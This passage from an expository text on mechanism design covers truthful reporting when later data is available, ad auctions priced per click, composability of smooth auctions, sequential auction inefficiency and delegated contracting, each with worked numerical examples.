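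The method can be applied to the customer's assistant that wants the insurer to pay £100 more than the actual loss. When the insurer could only listen, the assistant could credibly report only whether the loss was above or below £300. If the insurer will see the receipts later, the method makes reporting the exact loss the assistant's best choice. Suppose both sides lose the square of the distance between the payment and what they want. The mechanism gives the assistant's wishes equal weight, so the efficient payment is £50 above the loss. The assistant pays 100²/4 = 2,500 squared pounds for its bias and receives the square of the amount by which its report corrects the insurer's estimate. If the report moves the estimate from £500 to the true £540, the assistant receives 1,600 and so pays 900 overall. If the true loss is £580, it receives 6,400 and gains 3,900 overall.

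In advertising, the later data are clicks. Bergemann and colleagues show that if every ad has the same click rate, the platform can charge the winner the second-highest value per click each time a user clicks. This fails if the rates differ. Suppose one advertiser values a click at 2 dollars and knows that 5% of users will click, while another values a click at 1 dollar and has a rate of 20%. Each showing is worth 10 cents to the first and 20 cents to the second. But the first can claim that everyone will click its ad, win the slot, and pay 1 dollar per click, which leaves it an average profit of 5 cents per showing. A correct charge would depend on how often users would have clicked the other ad, which the platform can't observe because it never showed them that ad.

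Later data can therefore replace the assumption of public conversion rates in some cases. It doesn't fix the separate auctions, which fail even when the rates are public. Bergemann and colleagues' positive result assumes that a single mechanism chooses the whole outcome to maximise total value, whereas the question auction maximises only what the advertisers expect to keep.

### When separate mechanisms combine well

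Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, give conditions under which separate mechanisms, each run without regard to the others, still produce a good overall result. They call a mechanism (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the current bids, each participant has an alternative bid such that

total utility from the alternatives ≥ λ · (best possible welfare) − μ · (total current payments),

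where each participant's utility assumes that only it switches. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the participants' actual utilities add up to at least the right-hand side. Welfare is the sum of utilities and payments, so adding the payments to both sides shows that it is at least λ times the best possible if μ is 1. For larger μ, the guarantee is λ/μ.

If smooth mechanisms run at the same time, the combination is smooth with the same λ and μ. If they run one after another, μ rises by 1. This lowers the guarantee, but it stays above zero however many mechanisms there are.

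| Auction | Several at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 63% | 32% |
| All-pay | 50% | 25% |
| Second-price, if nobody bids above its value | 50% | 50% |

These guarantees require that the outcomes of different mechanisms don't complement one another. For mechanisms that run in sequence, Syrgkanis and Tardos assume that a participant's total value is the value of the best thing it wins. For example, somebody who needs one hotel room may bid in ten auctions but gains nothing from winning a second room.

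A question and a slot are complements. In the running-shoes example, the slot is worth 15 to the trail shop without the terrain question and 30 after the question and a click. The question is worth nothing to the shop without the slot. The proof assumes that each participant can bid for its own part of the best outcome, which isn't possible with 30 types of user. In the VCG version, an advertiser that raised its bid enough to get the revealing question would pay about 0.032, while its own share of the benefit is 0.00004.

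Sequential auctions can also be inefficient without complements if bidders value a set of items at more than its best item alone. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) reports that sequential second-price auctions can be arbitrarily inefficient even when each bidder's values for the items simply add up. Sequential first-price auctions lose at most half of the value if each bidder wants one item, but the loss has no limit if bidders want several items and value each extra one less. *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (2013) finds that mixing bidders who want one item with bidders whose values add up is enough to cause a loss that grows with the number of bidders and items. The results of early auctions change the competition in later ones, and bidders exploit this.

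### Contracts through a delegate

A chain of contracts can also work well under the right assumptions. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) considers a principal who can deal with an agent only through a delegate. Both the delegate and the agent have private information. The principal's only tool is to decide in advance which menus of contracts the delegate may offer.

They prove that the principal can achieve exactly the outcomes that a central mechanism could achieve under a stricter condition for the agent. The agent has to find honesty and participation worthwhile even after learning what the delegate knows, because the delegate's menu can reveal that information, while the delegate only has to find them worthwhile on average, given its beliefs about the agent.

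Suppose the insurer uses a claims handler to hire a garage. The handler can tell whether a repair is urgent, and the job costs the garage £500 either way. If urgent and ordinary repairs are equally common, under a central mechanism the garage could agree in advance to take £800 for urgent jobs and £300 for ordinary ones, because it would make an average profit of £50. But a handler who offers £300 reveals that the job is ordinary, and the garage refuses. So an insurer that hires through a handler can use only contracts that pay at least £500 for each kind of job.

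This restriction does more harm in some settings than in others. Thereze and Vaidya show that a seller can use an intermediary without losing any revenue if the seller sets the resale price and agrees to buy back unsold goods. But if the delegate and the agent jointly own an asset, no set of permitted menus can always transfer it to whoever values it more, even when their shares are similar enough for a central mechanism to do so.

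The theorem assumes that the delegate's information doesn't affect what a contract is worth to the agent, as with the garage's fixed cost. It also holds in some cases where both parties' payoffs depend on the same facts, provided the agent knows more about those facts than the delegate. Sponsored questions meet neither condition, because the first stage supplies information that the bidders lack and that changes the slot's value to each of them. The principal in the theorem can also choose the permitted menus with the final outcome in mind, while the question auction has to follow the bids.
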